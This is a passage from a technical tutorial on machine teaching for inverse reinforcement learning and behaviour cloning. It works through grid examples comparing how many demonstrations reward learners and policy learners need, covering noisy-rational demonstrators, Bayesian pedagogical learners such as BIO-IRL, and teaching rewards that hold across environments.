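In the six-cell grid, a learner that stores a policy needs five state-action pairs, one for each cell where the agent can act. A consistent reward learner needs only two, moving down from the top right and moving up from the bottom left, and finds the other three actions by planning. If the demonstrations are whole trajectories, the reward learner needs one and the policy learner needs two, because the path from the top right covers every white cell but never enters the grey one. In the 9 × 9 grids of Brown and Niekum, SCOT selected about 17 pairs, while a learner that stores a policy would need 81.

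However, step 4 doesn't follow from the other three. In the example with offers spread evenly around a circle, the reward has only three weights, but each state adds its own facet, so the teacher must show them all.

### Two boards out of 15,624

The diamond game of Bharti and colleagues shows that a learner without a reward can still need few demonstrations. The correct move is to take the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost of these if there is a tie. Their learner scores slots only by position and number of edges and never plans, yet two boards are enough to teach it. A learner that stored an action for each board would have to see all 15,624.

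The first of the two boards could have a square in slot 1, a triangle in slot 6 and nothing in between. The teacher picks the square, so one extra edge must outweigh five places to the right. This board alone also fits the weights (−1, 10) for position and edges, which would make the learner pick the leftmost of several tied diamonds. The second board could have squares in slots 5 and 6. The teacher picks slot 6, so a position further to the right must score higher. This board alone also fits the weights (1, 0.1), which would make the learner pick a triangle in slot 6 over a square in slot 1.

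Together, the two boards leave only weights that give the right choice everywhere. One board can't do this alone, because the teacher never picks slot 1 when there is a tie. The minimum therefore stays at two for any larger number of slots, including ten, where there are 9,765,624 boards.

In *On the Complexity of Teaching a Family of Linear Behavior Cloning Learners* (2024), Bharti, Wright and colleagues extended this work to a class of learners that learn in different ways. Two examples can be enough to teach a support vector machine, but the same two may not teach the other learners. They proved that a set of demonstrations teaches every consistent linear learner if and only if it teaches the one that keeps all consistent weights and has no preference among them.

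They also tested their greedy algorithm on a programming exercise for children. A turtle has to reach a goal in a maze, and the learner assembles code from blocks that turn the turtle, move it one cell or repeat the move several times. A repeat block carries the same penalty as two simple ones, so it is better only for three or more moves. In a 5 × 5 maze, the algorithm selected five demonstrations, one for each kind of block, although the turtle and goal alone have 25 × 4 × 24 = 2,400 possible arrangements. They then trained a support vector machine, a perceptron and a logistic regression on these demonstrations, and all three learned the policy without error.

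### A separate reward for every action

The diamond learner needs fewer demonstrations even though it uses no reward. The opposite test keeps the reward and the planning but removes the restriction to a few features, so the learner considers every reward R(s, a) possible, with a separate number for each action in each state.

The value of the teacher's policy depends only on the rewards of the actions she takes. If b is an action she doesn't take in state s, its constraint is

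Q(s, π(s)) ≥ R(s, b) + γ E[V(s′)].

The term R(s, b) appears only in this constraint. Raising R(s, b) far enough breaks the constraint without affecting the others, so no combination of the others can imply it. Therefore none of the |S|(|A| − 1) constraints is redundant. Each demonstrated state-action pair gives the learner at most |A| − 1 of them, so the teacher has to show every state, just as she does for a stored policy.

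A consistent learner does no better. Suppose the teacher shows every cell of the grid except the bottom right. In the cells it saw, the learner can assign a reward of 0 to each demonstrated action and −1 to each alternative. In the bottom right, it can assign 0 to going left and 0.1 to bumping into the lower wall. Staying there forever then has a discounted return of 1. Moving there from the bottom middle would return −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1, which is worse than the 0 for going left. Every demonstrated action remains optimal, but the learner never leaves the bottom right.

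If the learner assumes that the reward depends only on the cell, the teacher can leave out one pair. The values of the six cells under her policy can then be any six numbers. Her policy is optimal when the cells rank, from highest value to lowest with ties allowed, as terminal, bottom left, bottom middle, bottom right, and then the top right and grey cells in either order. The grey cell's own constraints follow from this ranking, so the learner doesn't need to see the teacher act there. She can't omit any of the other four cells, but they all lie on the trajectory from the top right.

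| What the learner considers possible | Free numbers | State-action pairs needed | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any action in each cell | none | 5 | 2 |
| Any reward for each action in each cell | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| Any reward for each cell | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| One reward for white cells and one for grey | 2 | 2 | 1 |

All three reward learners in the table know the grid and can plan. Knowing the environment saves at most one of the five pairs. The rest of the saving comes from assuming that all white cells are worth the same.

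### Six ways to behave

There are 4⁵ = 1,024 ways to assign one action to each of the five cells. For a learner that considers only the two colour weights, just six of these can be optimal, apart from ties at the boundaries.

| Weights | Top right | Grey | Bottom left | Bottom middle | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₀ < 0, w₁ < 2.539w₀ | down | left | up | left | left |
| w₀ < 0, 2.539w₀ < w₁ < w₀ | left | left | up | left | left |
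| w₀ < 0, w₀ < w₁ < 0.1w₀ | left | left | up | up | left or up |
| w₀ < 0, 0.1w₀ < w₁ < 0 | left | up | up | up | left or up |
| w₁ > 0, w₁ > w₀ | left | up | right | up | left or up |
| w₀ > 0, w₁ < w₀ | down, up or right | right or down | left, right or down | left, right or down | any |

The teacher's policy is in the first row. Going down from the top right is optimal only in the first and last rows, and going up from the bottom left rules out the last.

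A learner that has this table but knows nothing about rewards or the layout of the grid also needs only those two pairs, because they leave one row. The reward learner uses planning to get the table from two weights and a map, but once the table exists, planning has no effect on the number of demonstrations. That number depends on the set of possible targets, as Goldman and Kearns found for concepts.

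Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version for experts that choose better actions more often but not always. The paper compares a learner that fits a reward to the demonstrations with one that fits a policy directly, but considers only the policies that some reward in the same class would produce. The two learners reach the same answer from any set of demonstrations if the environment has no randomness, but otherwise they agree only in the limit of unlimited data. A policy can also be converted into a reward, by using the logarithm of the probability it gives to each action as the reward for that action.

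A policy learner can even need fewer demonstrations than the reward learner. If it scores each action in the grid by w·μ(s, a), using the teacher's discounted feature counts, it enforces the same constraints that the teacher calculates, so the single pair "down from the top right" is enough. But computing those counts requires the teacher's policy, so the features already contain much of what the learner is meant to learn. An advantage of teaching a reward is that colours are easy to write down, and planning turns them into features that account for what happens many steps later.

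### When the map or the features are wrong

A reward learner depends on its model of the environment. If it wrongly believes that the terminal cell leads back to itself, all routes through white cells seem equally good to it. The two teaching pairs are still optimal under this model, so the learner can't detect its mistake from them. Even with the teacher's exact weights, it may stay in the bottom right forever and get a return of −10 instead of −3.439. A learner that stores a policy needs five pairs, but it doesn't need a model of the environment.

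Wrong features are worse, because no number of demonstrations can compensate for them. Suppose the bottom-middle cell is flooded and carries a penalty of 10 for the teacher, although it is white like its neighbours. From the bottom right, she goes up and through the grey cell, for a return of −5.059. A learner whose only features are colours can explain this only if grey is at least as good as white. But the teacher also goes left from the bottom middle, which means that grey is no better than white. After seeing all five cells, the learner concludes that the colours are equally bad. It therefore rates the two routes from the bottom right equally and may walk through the flood, for a return of −11.539. A learner that stored the policy instead would act correctly in every cell.

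Linear policy learners can also have the wrong features. A learner that scores a move only by the colour of the next cell can't learn the teacher's original policy, because going down from the top right and bumping into the wall both lead to a white cell.

### When nobody chooses the demonstrations

The gap between the two approaches is smaller when demonstrations begin at random. If the five cells are equally likely starting points, the reward learner needs a trajectory from the top right, which takes five trajectories on average. The policy learner needs one from the top right and one from the grey cell, which takes 7.5 on average. For a 95 per cent chance of having enough, the reward learner needs 14 trajectories and the policy learner needs 17.

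*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives a general bound for the stored policy. If the expert can reach |S| states and a random trajectory visits each of them with probability at least p, then N trajectories miss at least one of these states with probability at most |S|(1 − p)ᴺ. For the grid, with p = 0.2, the bound gives 21 trajectories instead of the exact 17.

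Abbeel and Ng's learner tries to match the expert's discounted feature counts. It must estimate one average per feature, so the number of trajectories it needs grows with the number of features and does not depend on the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy.

Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) compare known bounds for both kinds of learner in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*. The number of trajectories needed grows in proportion to the number of states, both for stored policies and for reward learners without features, the case that matches the unrestricted rewards in the grid. More generally, a learner that copies needs a number of trajectories proportional to the logarithm of the number of policies it considers possible, while for a reward learner the number is proportional to the logarithm of the size of its set of rewards.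 In the grid, the natural logarithm is about 6.9 for the 1,024 policies and about 1.8 for the six patterns.

The reward learner in Li and colleagues' analysis has to explore an unknown environment, which copying does not require. Its bound also worsens more when the environment is random. If the expert always chooses the same action in each state but the outcomes are random, the bound for copying grows with 1/ε, where ε is the permitted policy loss, and the bound for reward learning grows with 1/ε² (100 versus 10,000 at ε = 0.01). Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that copying needs only the expert's actions, while their reward learner has to reproduce how often the expert visits each state, which varies from run to run. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that reward learning must do worse in this setting.

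Their algorithm did better than copying on each of three simulated robots. On the hardest, a humanoid, the expert scored 5,884.6, their algorithm 5,816.4 and copying 342.5. Two other methods that also compare the learner's behaviour with the expert's scored only 1,614.4 and 2,014.4. Much of the gain must therefore come from something else in the algorithm, probably its learned model of the robot.

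Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour find that neither learning the reward nor learning the policy is better in general when both learners have the same number of features. If the expert fits the learner's assumptions and the environment has no randomness, the error of a reward learner with d features shrinks in proportion to d/n after n trajectories. They point out that a linear policy learner with d features has the same rate. They prefer learning the reward when few features describe the expert's reward but its policy is hard to write down. They prefer learning the policy when few features describe the policy but no reward in the class would produce it.

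*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a bound for an expert without randomness that, as Li and colleagues list it, doesn't grow with the number of steps as long as the total reward stays within a fixed limit. Researchers had long thought that copying suffers on long tasks, because the number of demonstrations appeared to grow with the square of the number of steps. Small errors can still carry a copying learner into states it has never seen, but Bharti and colleagues note that a complete teaching set removes this problem because the learner then makes no errors.

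### A rule of choice

The choice depends mainly on whether the learner will act in a different setting. If the same actions will lead to different states, or the discount factor will change, the teacher should teach the reward, because a copied policy can't adjust. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that a reward built from the expert's action probabilities is enough to compare any two policies as long as the environment and the discount factor stay fixed. In that case, copying the policy provides all the information needed. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the demonstrations needed to learn a reward that carries over to a different setting.

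If the environment will stay the same, the teacher should choose the shorter description of the behaviour. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) recommends the same test and warns that inferring a reward often adds complexity. Teaching dimension turns the comparison into a calculation that the teacher can do before giving any demonstrations:

1. For the policy learner, check with a linear program whether some weights satisfy w·(φ(s, a) − φ(s, b)) ≥ 1 for every state s, with the teacher's action a and every alternative b.
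2. For the reward learner, do the same with the discounted feature counts μ(s, a) and μ(s, b).
3. If only one of the programs has a solution, use that learner. If both do, remove the redundant constraints, find a small cover for each, and choose the learner that needs fewer demonstrations.
4. If neither has a solution, find better features or show every state.

The colour learner in the flooded grid fails the check in step 2, which assumes that the teacher has a single best action in each state. Bharti and colleagues point out that consistent policy learners can learn only deterministic policies, so a teacher who wants to teach that two actions are equally good needs a different learner.

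The calculation ignores the possibility that the learner's model of the environment is wrong, and only the reward learner needs such a model. In a space as small as the six-cell grid, a teacher with any doubt about the learner's map should give the three extra demonstrations and teach the policy. Teaching the policy this way is impractical in a large space, so there she should look for policy features before relying on a map she doubts.

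## Teaching a learner that expects imperfect demonstrations

A consistent learner treats every demonstrated action as proof that no other action is better, so a single slip by the teacher can make it discard the right reward. Suppose the grid teacher with weights (−1, −3) once goes left from the top-right cell by mistake. The learner concludes that grey is at most 2.539 times as bad as white, which permanently rules out her weights. If she later goes down from the same cell, the learner keeps only the rewards under which the two routes tie.

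Many IRL algorithms assume a noisy-rational demonstrator, who usually picks the better action but sometimes picks a worse one. This assumption changes which demonstrations are worth giving and how many a teacher needs.

### The noisy-rational likelihood

If the reward weights are w, a noisy-rational demonstrator in state s chooses action a with probability

P(a | s, w) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b)),

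where the sum runs over all the actions b in that state and the Q-values are those of the best policy for w. The number β sets how reliable the choices are. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks at random, and as β grows without limit she makes no errors.

In the top-right cell of the grid, the teacher's Q-values differ by at most 0.6, so at β = 1 she goes down only 36 per cent of the time, left 24 per cent, and up and right 20 per cent each. At β = 10 she goes down 98 per cent of the time.

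The learner starts with a prior probability P(w) for each weight vector and multiplies it by the probability of every action it sees:

P(w | D) ∝ P(w) × the product of P(a | s, w) over all pairs (s, a) in D.

Every factor in the product is greater than zero, so no demonstration excludes a weight vector. The teacher therefore can't rule out everything outside the behavioural equivalence class, and needs another standard of success. She can require the learner to give the class a high probability, such as 99 per cent, or she can require a low expected policy loss, which is the average loss over all rewards, weighted by the probability the learner gives each.

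### Why repetition counts

Each repeat of a demonstration multiplies a noisy-rational learner's odds again, whereas a consistent learner gains nothing from a second copy. Suppose there are two candidate rewards with even prior odds, two actions, and β = 1. The demonstrated action has a Q-value 2 higher than the alternative under the true reward and 2 lower under the rival. Its probability is therefore 0.881 under the true reward and 0.119 under the rival, a ratio of e², or about 7.4. Two identical demonstrations raise the learner's probability for the true reward to 98.2 per cent, and three raise it above 99 per cent, with odds of e⁶, or about 403 to 1.

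If the gap is +g under one reward and −g under the other, each demonstration multiplies the odds by exp(βg). Reaching 99 per cent confidence means reaching odds of 99 to 1, which takes ln(99)/(βg) demonstrations, rounded up. With β = 1 and g = 0.2, that is 23 demonstrations.

The teacher needs more demonstrations when the learner has a strong prior against the true reward. If the rival reward starts out nine times as probable, the teacher needs 4 demonstrations for the gap of 2 and 34 for the gap of 0.2.

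The table compares the two standards of success at β = 1 and even prior odds. The last column assumes the learner draws a reward at random from its beliefs and follows it, so its expected loss is g times the probability it still assigns to the rival.

| Gap g | Demonstrations for 99% confidence | Demonstrations for an expected loss of at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 23 | 0 |

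When the gap is 0.2, a learner that guesses is wrong half the time and loses 0.1 on average, so it meets the second standard without any teaching. A teacher who cares about return should therefore use her demonstrations on decisions with large gaps, while a teacher who wants the learner to match her behaviour needs most of her demonstrations for the decisions that affect return least.

### When close decisions mislead

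An error-free learner learns most from demonstrations in states where the teacher is nearly indifferent, such as the top-right cell, but for a noisy-rational learner these demonstrations can be evidence for the wrong reward.

A courier loses 1 for every step and 2.1 for crossing a patch of mud, with no discounting. At one fork she can cross the mud or take two extra steps around it. She takes the detour, which is better by 0.1. A rival reward has a mud penalty of 4, which makes the detour better by 2. At β = 1, the probability of the detour is 0.525 under her own reward and 0.881 under the rival, so each demonstration of the detour multiplies the odds in favour of the rival by 1.68. A learner that starts with even odds gives the rival a probability of 93 per cent after five demonstrations.

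The mistake matters at a second fork, where the way around the mud takes three extra steps. The courier crosses the mud there, but a learner with the rival reward takes the detour and loses 0.9. A demonstration at this fork is good evidence against the rival. Crossing the mud has a probability of 0.711 under the true reward and 0.269 under the rival, a ratio of 2.64, so five such demonstrations raise the learner's probability for the true reward from 50 to 99 per cent.

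The learner might also consider a second rival that is too lenient, with a mud penalty of 1. Taking the short detour is evidence against this rival, but crossing the mud at the second fork slightly favours it. A learner that assumes error-free demonstrations needs one at each fork, which together show that the penalty is between 2 and 3. If the teacher has only these two forks and wants the true reward to become 99 times as probable as either rival, she needs 11 demonstrations at each fork when β = 1, or 22 in all. When β = 10, one at each fork is enough.

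The teacher can still plan such a set with integer programming, but the program is no longer a set cover. For each rival, every demonstration raises or lowers the log odds by some amount, and the total must reach a threshold. The variables count copies of each demonstration, so they can be larger than 1.

Preference comparisons have the same weakness. Larian and colleagues model them with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a person prefers one trajectory to another depends on β times the difference in return. In the grid, the two comparisons that set a lower and an upper limit on how bad grey is hardly help at β = 1. The first, the detour over the short route, multiplies the odds of the teacher's weights against (−1, −2) by 1.58. The second, the short route over bumping into the wall and then taking the detour, divides those odds by 1.37, so even odds become 1.15 to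 1. Larian and colleagues give the noisy formulas but then let β go to infinity, so their 2026 algorithm chooses feedback as if people made no errors.

### Learners who are unsure what is optimal

A different version of the noisy learner is not misled in this way. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017) reverses the usual roles. The robot teaches by demonstrating perfectly, and the person watching can't tell exactly which behaviour is optimal under a given reward. To update its estimate of the person's belief in a candidate reward, the robot measures the distance d between the trajectory the person saw and the best trajectory for that candidate. In one family of models, the person discards the candidate only if d exceeds a threshold. In the other, the candidate's probability falls by a factor of exp(−λd), where λ sets how sensitive the person is to the difference.

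Huang and colleagues tried three distances with each family, for six models in total. The distance can be how much return the observed trajectory loses under the candidate reward, the physical distance between the two paths, or a check of whether the paths use the same strategy, such as merging in front of another car instead of behind it.

Huang and colleagues point out that the model with the exponential and the loss in return matches maximum-entropy IRL, where the demonstrator is noisy and the learner reasons exactly. The two models give the same relative probabilities of trajectories under one fixed reward. They can differ when a learner compares rewards, because a noisy-rational probability also depends on how good the alternatives are. Huang and colleagues left out the normalisation that accounts for this in their experiments, but report that including it gave very similar results in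 their driving task.

Without normalisation, the true reward always has d = 0 and gets the highest possible score. The courier's short detour is optimal under both the penalty of 2.1 and the rival of 4, so both score 1 and the learner's belief doesn't change. Crossing the mud at the second fork still scores 1 under the true reward but only exp(−1) = 0.37 under the rival if λ is 1. Close decisions can therefore be uninformative for this learner, but they can't move it away from the true reward. Repeated demonstrations still add evidence, and it again takes five at the second fork to reach 99 per cent belief in the true reward.

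Huang and colleagues choose up to ten examples greedily, stopping early if no further example raises the probability of the true reward. The greedy choice has a guarantee only for the learner that discards rewards outright, and not for the exponential models, because discarded rewards stay discarded and different examples can discard the same ones.

The number of examples also depends on a noise setting that the designers pick. They reasoned that people should need several examples and chose settings that produce several, so the length of the teaching set is partly an assumption.

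In the user study, one of the approximate models taught people significantly better than the exact model, and the others did about as well as the exact one. People also tended to do better when the examples covered every strategy the car might use, which meant showing it brake and merge behind as well as cut in front. Combining an approximate model with a requirement to cover all strategies gave the best results. These results support allowing for human error, but they don't show that any particular formula for the error is right.

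Close decisions may also have contributed to SCOT's weak results with human learners. Lee and colleagues write that its demonstrations "delicately straddle decision-making boundaries", but their experiment can't separate the effect of close decisions from that of showing only two or three demonstrations.

### Scale, reliability and what a noisy policy reveals

Doubling the weights doesn't change an error-free teacher's choices, but it makes a noisy-rational teacher more reliable. The formula contains β and w only as the product βw, so a learner can't distinguish a reliable teacher with small weights from an unreliable one with large weights. If the learner assumes β = 1 when the true value is 10, it infers weights ten times too large. This error is harmless by itself, because larger weights in the same direction lead to the same behaviour.

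A learner that expects mistakes can overestimate the scale of the weights if a teacher shows only her best actions, because perfect choices look like evidence of large gaps in value between actions, and so of large weights. In the grid at β = 1, the teacher's own weights (−1, −3) give "down from the top right" a probability of 0.36. The weights (−10, −25) give it 0.41, even though they make the short route through the grey cell better. Repeating this demonstration, the best one for an error-free learner, therefore slowly moves a learner that expects mistakes towards (−10, −25) and away from the teacher's own weights.

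One remedy is to fix the size of the weights in advance. If their absolute values must add up to 4, as they do for (−1, −3), the teacher's reward makes going down more probable than any reward that leads to different behaviour does. Another remedy is to assume a large β. Brown and Niekum used β = 100 in their experiments, and at that value the courier's short detour favours the harsher rival by a factor of only 1.00005. But a learner with β = 100 tolerates mistakes in demonstrations almost as poorly as one that expects none.

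A noisy teacher can also reveal more than a perfect one. For any two actions in a state, the formula gives

ln(P(a | s) / P(b | s)) = β(Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)).

A learner that knows all the probabilities therefore knows the best policy and the size of every Q-value gap, multiplied by β. With a linear reward, each scaled gap is βw·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)), and the counts μ follow from the best policy. The learner therefore has linear equations for βw instead of inequalities.

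In the top-right cell, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of down and up is 0.5905, which gives βw₀ = −1. The ratio between down and left then gives βw₁ = −3. The full noisy policy in this cell shows that grey is exactly three times as bad as white, which an error-free teacher could never convey. But estimating the logarithm of the ratio between down and left with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 700 observations of the teacher in that cell.

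Even unlimited data leaves some ambiguity about the reward. If the learner allows any reward for each move, potential shaping shifts the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the gaps between them and the action probabilities stay the same. This is why Cao, Cohen and Szpruch needed a second discount factor or a sufficiently different environment to recover the reward.

The equations also hold only if the teacher chooses at random according to the formula. Suppose the courier always demonstrates her best action and visits both forks equally often. The mud penalty that makes her choices most probable is then 2.5, halfway between the two detours, and repeating the demonstrations never moves the estimate to 2.1. If she took the short detour 52.5 per cent of the time, as the formula specifies, the learner would eventually find 2.1. A teacher who selects good demonstrations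 therefore breaks the assumption that lets the learner recover the exact reward.

### Teachers and learners who reason about each other

The learners described so far use the probability of the demonstrated action in its state, but they infer nothing from the teacher's choice of starting state. A learner that takes into account that it is being taught can also consider what a helpful teacher would have shown under each reward.

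*A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) presents a Bayesian model of this kind for concepts. It assumes pedagogical sampling, in which the teacher picks the example that will help the learner most. The paper contrasts this with two simpler assumptions about where examples come from. Under weak sampling, somebody picks an object at random and says whether it is, for instance, a cat. Under strong sampling, somebody picks a random cat, which gives more support to smaller concepts that include the example, because each member of a small concept is more likely to be picked.

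The teacher's choice depends on what the learner will infer, and the learner's inference depends on how the teacher chooses:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) P(h)

Here d is the data, h is the hypothesis, and α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful data. At α = 0 the teacher chooses data at random. One can start with a learner that only checks whether each hypothesis is consistent with the data, then apply the two equations in turn until the probabilities converge.

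The grid is small enough to do this by hand. The learner considers three equally likely rewards, and the teacher shows one complete trajectory, starting from either the bottom middle or the top right. The table lists the rewards under which each trajectory is optimal.

| Trajectory | (−1, −3) | (−1, −2) | (−1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom middle: left, up | yes | yes | no |
| Bottom middle: up, left | no | no | yes |
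| Top right: down, left, left, up | yes | no | no |
| Top right: left, left | no | yes | yes |

No single trajectory identifies (−1, −2) for a consistent learner, so its teacher needs two. A learner that knows the teacher is choosing carefully can infer more from seeing "left, up" from the bottom middle, because a teacher with (−1, −3) would have preferred the detour from the top right, which identifies (−1, −3) at once. With α = 2, the first round of this reasoning raises the probability of (−1, −2) from 50 to 71 per cent, the second to 87 and the third to 97, and further rounds take it towards 100, so one trajectory is enough. With α = 1, the teacher is less selective and the probability never rises above two thirds.

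The learner here infers something from the teacher's choice of example. It does so by assuming that the teacher wants to help, not by using a code agreed on beforehand, which Goldman and Kearns excluded. Because the number of demonstrations depends on that assumption, it isn't comparable with a teaching dimension for consistent learners.

Shafto and colleagues tested their model in games where people played both roles, with rule-based, prototype and causal concepts, and they report good fits in all three experiments. They also cite evidence that infants respond to being taught. In a well-known task, ten-month-olds who have seen a toy hidden repeatedly in one place keep searching there after watching an adult hide it somewhere else. The infants made this error less often when the adult left out cues a teacher might use, which were calling the child's name and looking back and forth between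 the child and the hiding place.

The teacher of a Bayesian learner must also overcome the learner's prior. The framework in Zhu's 2013 paper covers Bayesian learners whose models belong to the exponential family, which includes the normal distribution. Suppose a learner has a normal prior over an unknown mean, with mean 0 and variance 1, and treats each example as a measurement with variance 1. The teacher can move the learner's estimate to 10 with one example at 20 or ten examples at 11. A teacher who demonstrates optimal behaviour can't exaggerate like this, and has to rely on repetition and on decisions where the best action is much better than the alternatives.

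*Toward a general, scaleable framework for Bayesian teaching* (2016) presents a sampling method that makes such teaching possible for more complicated models. The teacher selects data that are distributed quite differently from ordinary samples, and these data help most when the learner sees only a few examples.

### Showing a task and doing it

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) applied Bayesian teaching to rewards, using a model with three layers. A person who is merely doing a task follows the noisy-rational formula. An observer uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward from what that person does. A person who is showing the task picks a trajectory with probability proportional to the observer's resulting belief in the true reward, raised to the power α. Because the model stops at three layers, the person showing the task assumes that the observer doesn't know it is a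 lesson.

In their first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some were told only to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner which goal was the right one, for a bonus that depended on the partner's success. Any route reveals the goal by the end, but some reveal it earlier. For example, a person who starts by going right could be heading for either the top right or the lower right, so the model predicts that someone showing the top-right goal will go up first. On the two goals where the model made such a prediction, people who were showing took the more revealing route in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were only doing the task. The people who were showing also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the model did not predict.

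The second experiment is closer to teaching a linear reward. The grid had a goal, white tiles and tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible rewards. The 58 participants all knew which colours were safe. Those doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing it walked over more of the safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and went back and forth between tiles. Participants showing the task revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those doing it.

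Going back and forth makes sense for a noisy-rational learner because each repetition adds evidence. Suppose a person chooses between a coloured tile and an otherwise equal white one. At β = 1, the learner expects the person to step on the coloured tile with probability 0.5 if it is safe and 0.119 if it carries a 2-point penalty. Each visit multiplies the odds that the colour is safe by 4.2, so four visits raise even odds to more than 300 to 1. The same path could badly mislead a learner that assumes error-free demonstrations and has a discount factor below 1, because delaying the goal is not optimal under the true reward.

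Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of trajectories to a standard maximum-likelihood IRL algorithm, which does not model teaching. It recovered the true weights better from the people who were showing than from those who were doing. However, the two groups won about the same number of points, since safe tiles in this task carried no penalty. In the six-cell grid, where every white cell gives a reward of −1, each loop would lower the teacher's total reward.

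### A learner that expects informative demonstrations

Brown and Niekum brought the other half of Bayesian teaching, a learner that knows it is being taught, to inverse reinforcement learning. Their Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL) multiplies the usual likelihood by a second factor:

P(D | R) ∝ exp(−λ × infoGap(D, R)) × the product of P(a | s, R) over all pairs (s, a) in D.

The information gap measures how far the demonstrations differ in informativeness from those a good teacher of R would have given. The number λ sets how much the learner trusts the teacher to choose well, and λ = 0 gives ordinary Bayesian IRL. For each candidate reward R, the learner does the following:

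1. Compute the optimal policy for R and the facets of its equivalence class.
2. Work out the constraints that the demonstrations would carry if R were the true reward.
3. Run SCOT for R and keep as many of its trajectories as the teacher has shown.
4. Score both sets by matching each of their constraints to the closest facet. A perfect match scores 1, the score falls in proportion to the angle between the two, and the total is divided by the number of facets.
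5. Take the absolute difference between the two scores.

Brown and Niekum illustrate the method on a row of states with three colours, orange, white and black, and two actions in each state. The learner sees one trajectory that is consistent with several policies, and ordinary Bayesian IRL gives all of their rewards the same likelihood. BIO-IRL favours the policy that treats orange and black as equally good and both as better than white. The teacher did not start at the left end and walk all the way to the right, as a good teacher would have done if black were always the best colour.

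In a larger test, a ball starts somewhere on a table and the demonstrator moves it into one of four bins at the corners. The reward has five weights, one for each bin and one for the table. Brown and Niekum drew 50 random rewards, used SCOT to generate the demonstrations, and gave them one at a time to both learners, with β = 100 and λ = 100. BIO-IRL learned more efficiently, as measured by both the share of wrong actions and policy loss.

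The test favours BIO-IRL because the teacher used the same algorithm that the learner assumes it uses. It shows how much a learner can gain when its model of the teacher is right. Brown and Niekum did not test BIO-IRL with teachers who choose demonstrations differently, and they list estimating how informative a demonstrator is as future work.

### When the teacher wasn't choosing carefully

The grid illustrates the risk. Suppose a teacher with weights (−1, −3) picks her starting cell without thinking and demonstrates "left, up" from the bottom middle. SCOT would have shown the detour from the top right. Her trajectory conveys one of the two facets exactly and misses the other by 23.5 degrees, so it scores 0.935 against SCOT's 1, a gap of 0.065. For the weights (−1, −2), the same trajectory is one of SCOT's three equally good first choices, and if SCOT picks it, the gap is zero.

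At λ = 1 this hardly matters, but the odds in favour of (−1, −2) are about 1.9 to 1 at λ = 10 and about 680 to 1 at λ = 100. An ordinary Bayesian learner with a large β would give the two rewards equal probability, but BIO-IRL puts almost all its probability on the wrong one and walks through the grey cell from the top right.

If the teacher repeats the same trajectory, the odds fall back to about 1.7 to 1, because a good teacher of (−1, −2) would have shown a different one the second time. A demonstration from the top right corrects the mistake completely. The risk of this mistake is greatest when the teacher stops early, which is also when the extra inference would save the most demonstrations.

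Human teachers probably fall between careless and optimal. In Cakmak and Lopes's study, few people chose an optimal set without advice, and the loops in Ho and colleagues' experiment are helpful but look nothing like SCOT's optimal paths. A large λ would therefore be risky with untrained people. A safer learner could put a prior on λ as well and infer from the demonstrations how carefully the teacher chooses them, although a few demonstrations give little evidence about this.

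The teacher can also be wrong about the learner, as the turn-taking teachers in Mirenzi and Admoni's simulations were. Their learner can correct the teacher by replying with an "understanding statement", a pair of trajectories ranked in the order the learner now believes is right. One version summarises the learner's average belief. The other uses the statement that is consistent with the learner's beliefs and rules out the most from its estimate of what the teacher thinks the learner knows.

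In simulation, the second version recovered more of the advantage the teachers had lost by taking turns. In a study where 101 people alternated with a simulated teacher, it also brought the learner's final weights closer to the true ones than either the summaries or no statements did. When Mirenzi and Admoni counted only the improvement from people's own teaching, the second version was better than no statements but not better than the summaries. Their analysis assumes that every comparison is error-free, so it doesn't show how well a learner can correct a teacher who also makes mistakes.

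## Teaching a reward that has to hold in several environments

A teaching set that is complete for one environment guarantees the right behaviour only in that environment. In the six-cell grid, the trajectory from the top right teaches the whole equivalence class of the weights (−1, −3). The learner may then choose (−1, −10), which produces the same actions in this grid but can produce different ones in other environments.

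Take a 3 × 3 grid with a wall in the centre, so that the other eight cells form a ring. As before, the top-left cell is terminal and the top-middle cell is grey. From the top right, the short route through the grey cell still returns −4.51, but the long route around the ring now visits seven white cells and returns −5.217, so the teacher goes through the grey cell. A learner with the weights (−1, −10) takes the long route and loses 0.707 compared with the teacher.

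The teacher could have avoided this by demonstrating in the ring. When she goes left from the top right, she shows that grey is at most 3.786 times as bad as white. From the cell below, the long way is shorter than from the top right, and she takes it, which shows that grey is at least 2.539 times as bad. The two trajectories leave a 6.7-degree wedge inside the six-cell grid's 21.5-degree class, so they teach the right behaviour in both grids.

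Larian and colleagues give a similar pair of white-and-grey grids with different layouts. Every reward that fits all the optimal demonstrations in one grid also fits those in the other, but not vice versa. To check that the pair was typical, they sampled 200 layouts of two rows and three columns, with one to five grey cells. Some layouts left only a thin wedge of rewards, while others, usually those with more grey cells, left a much larger region.

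### One class for all the feedback

Larian and colleagues combine feedback from several environments in a generalised behavioural equivalence class. Each piece of feedback means that some trajectory ξ⁺ is at least as good as another trajectory ξ⁻, which gives the constraint

w·(Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0,

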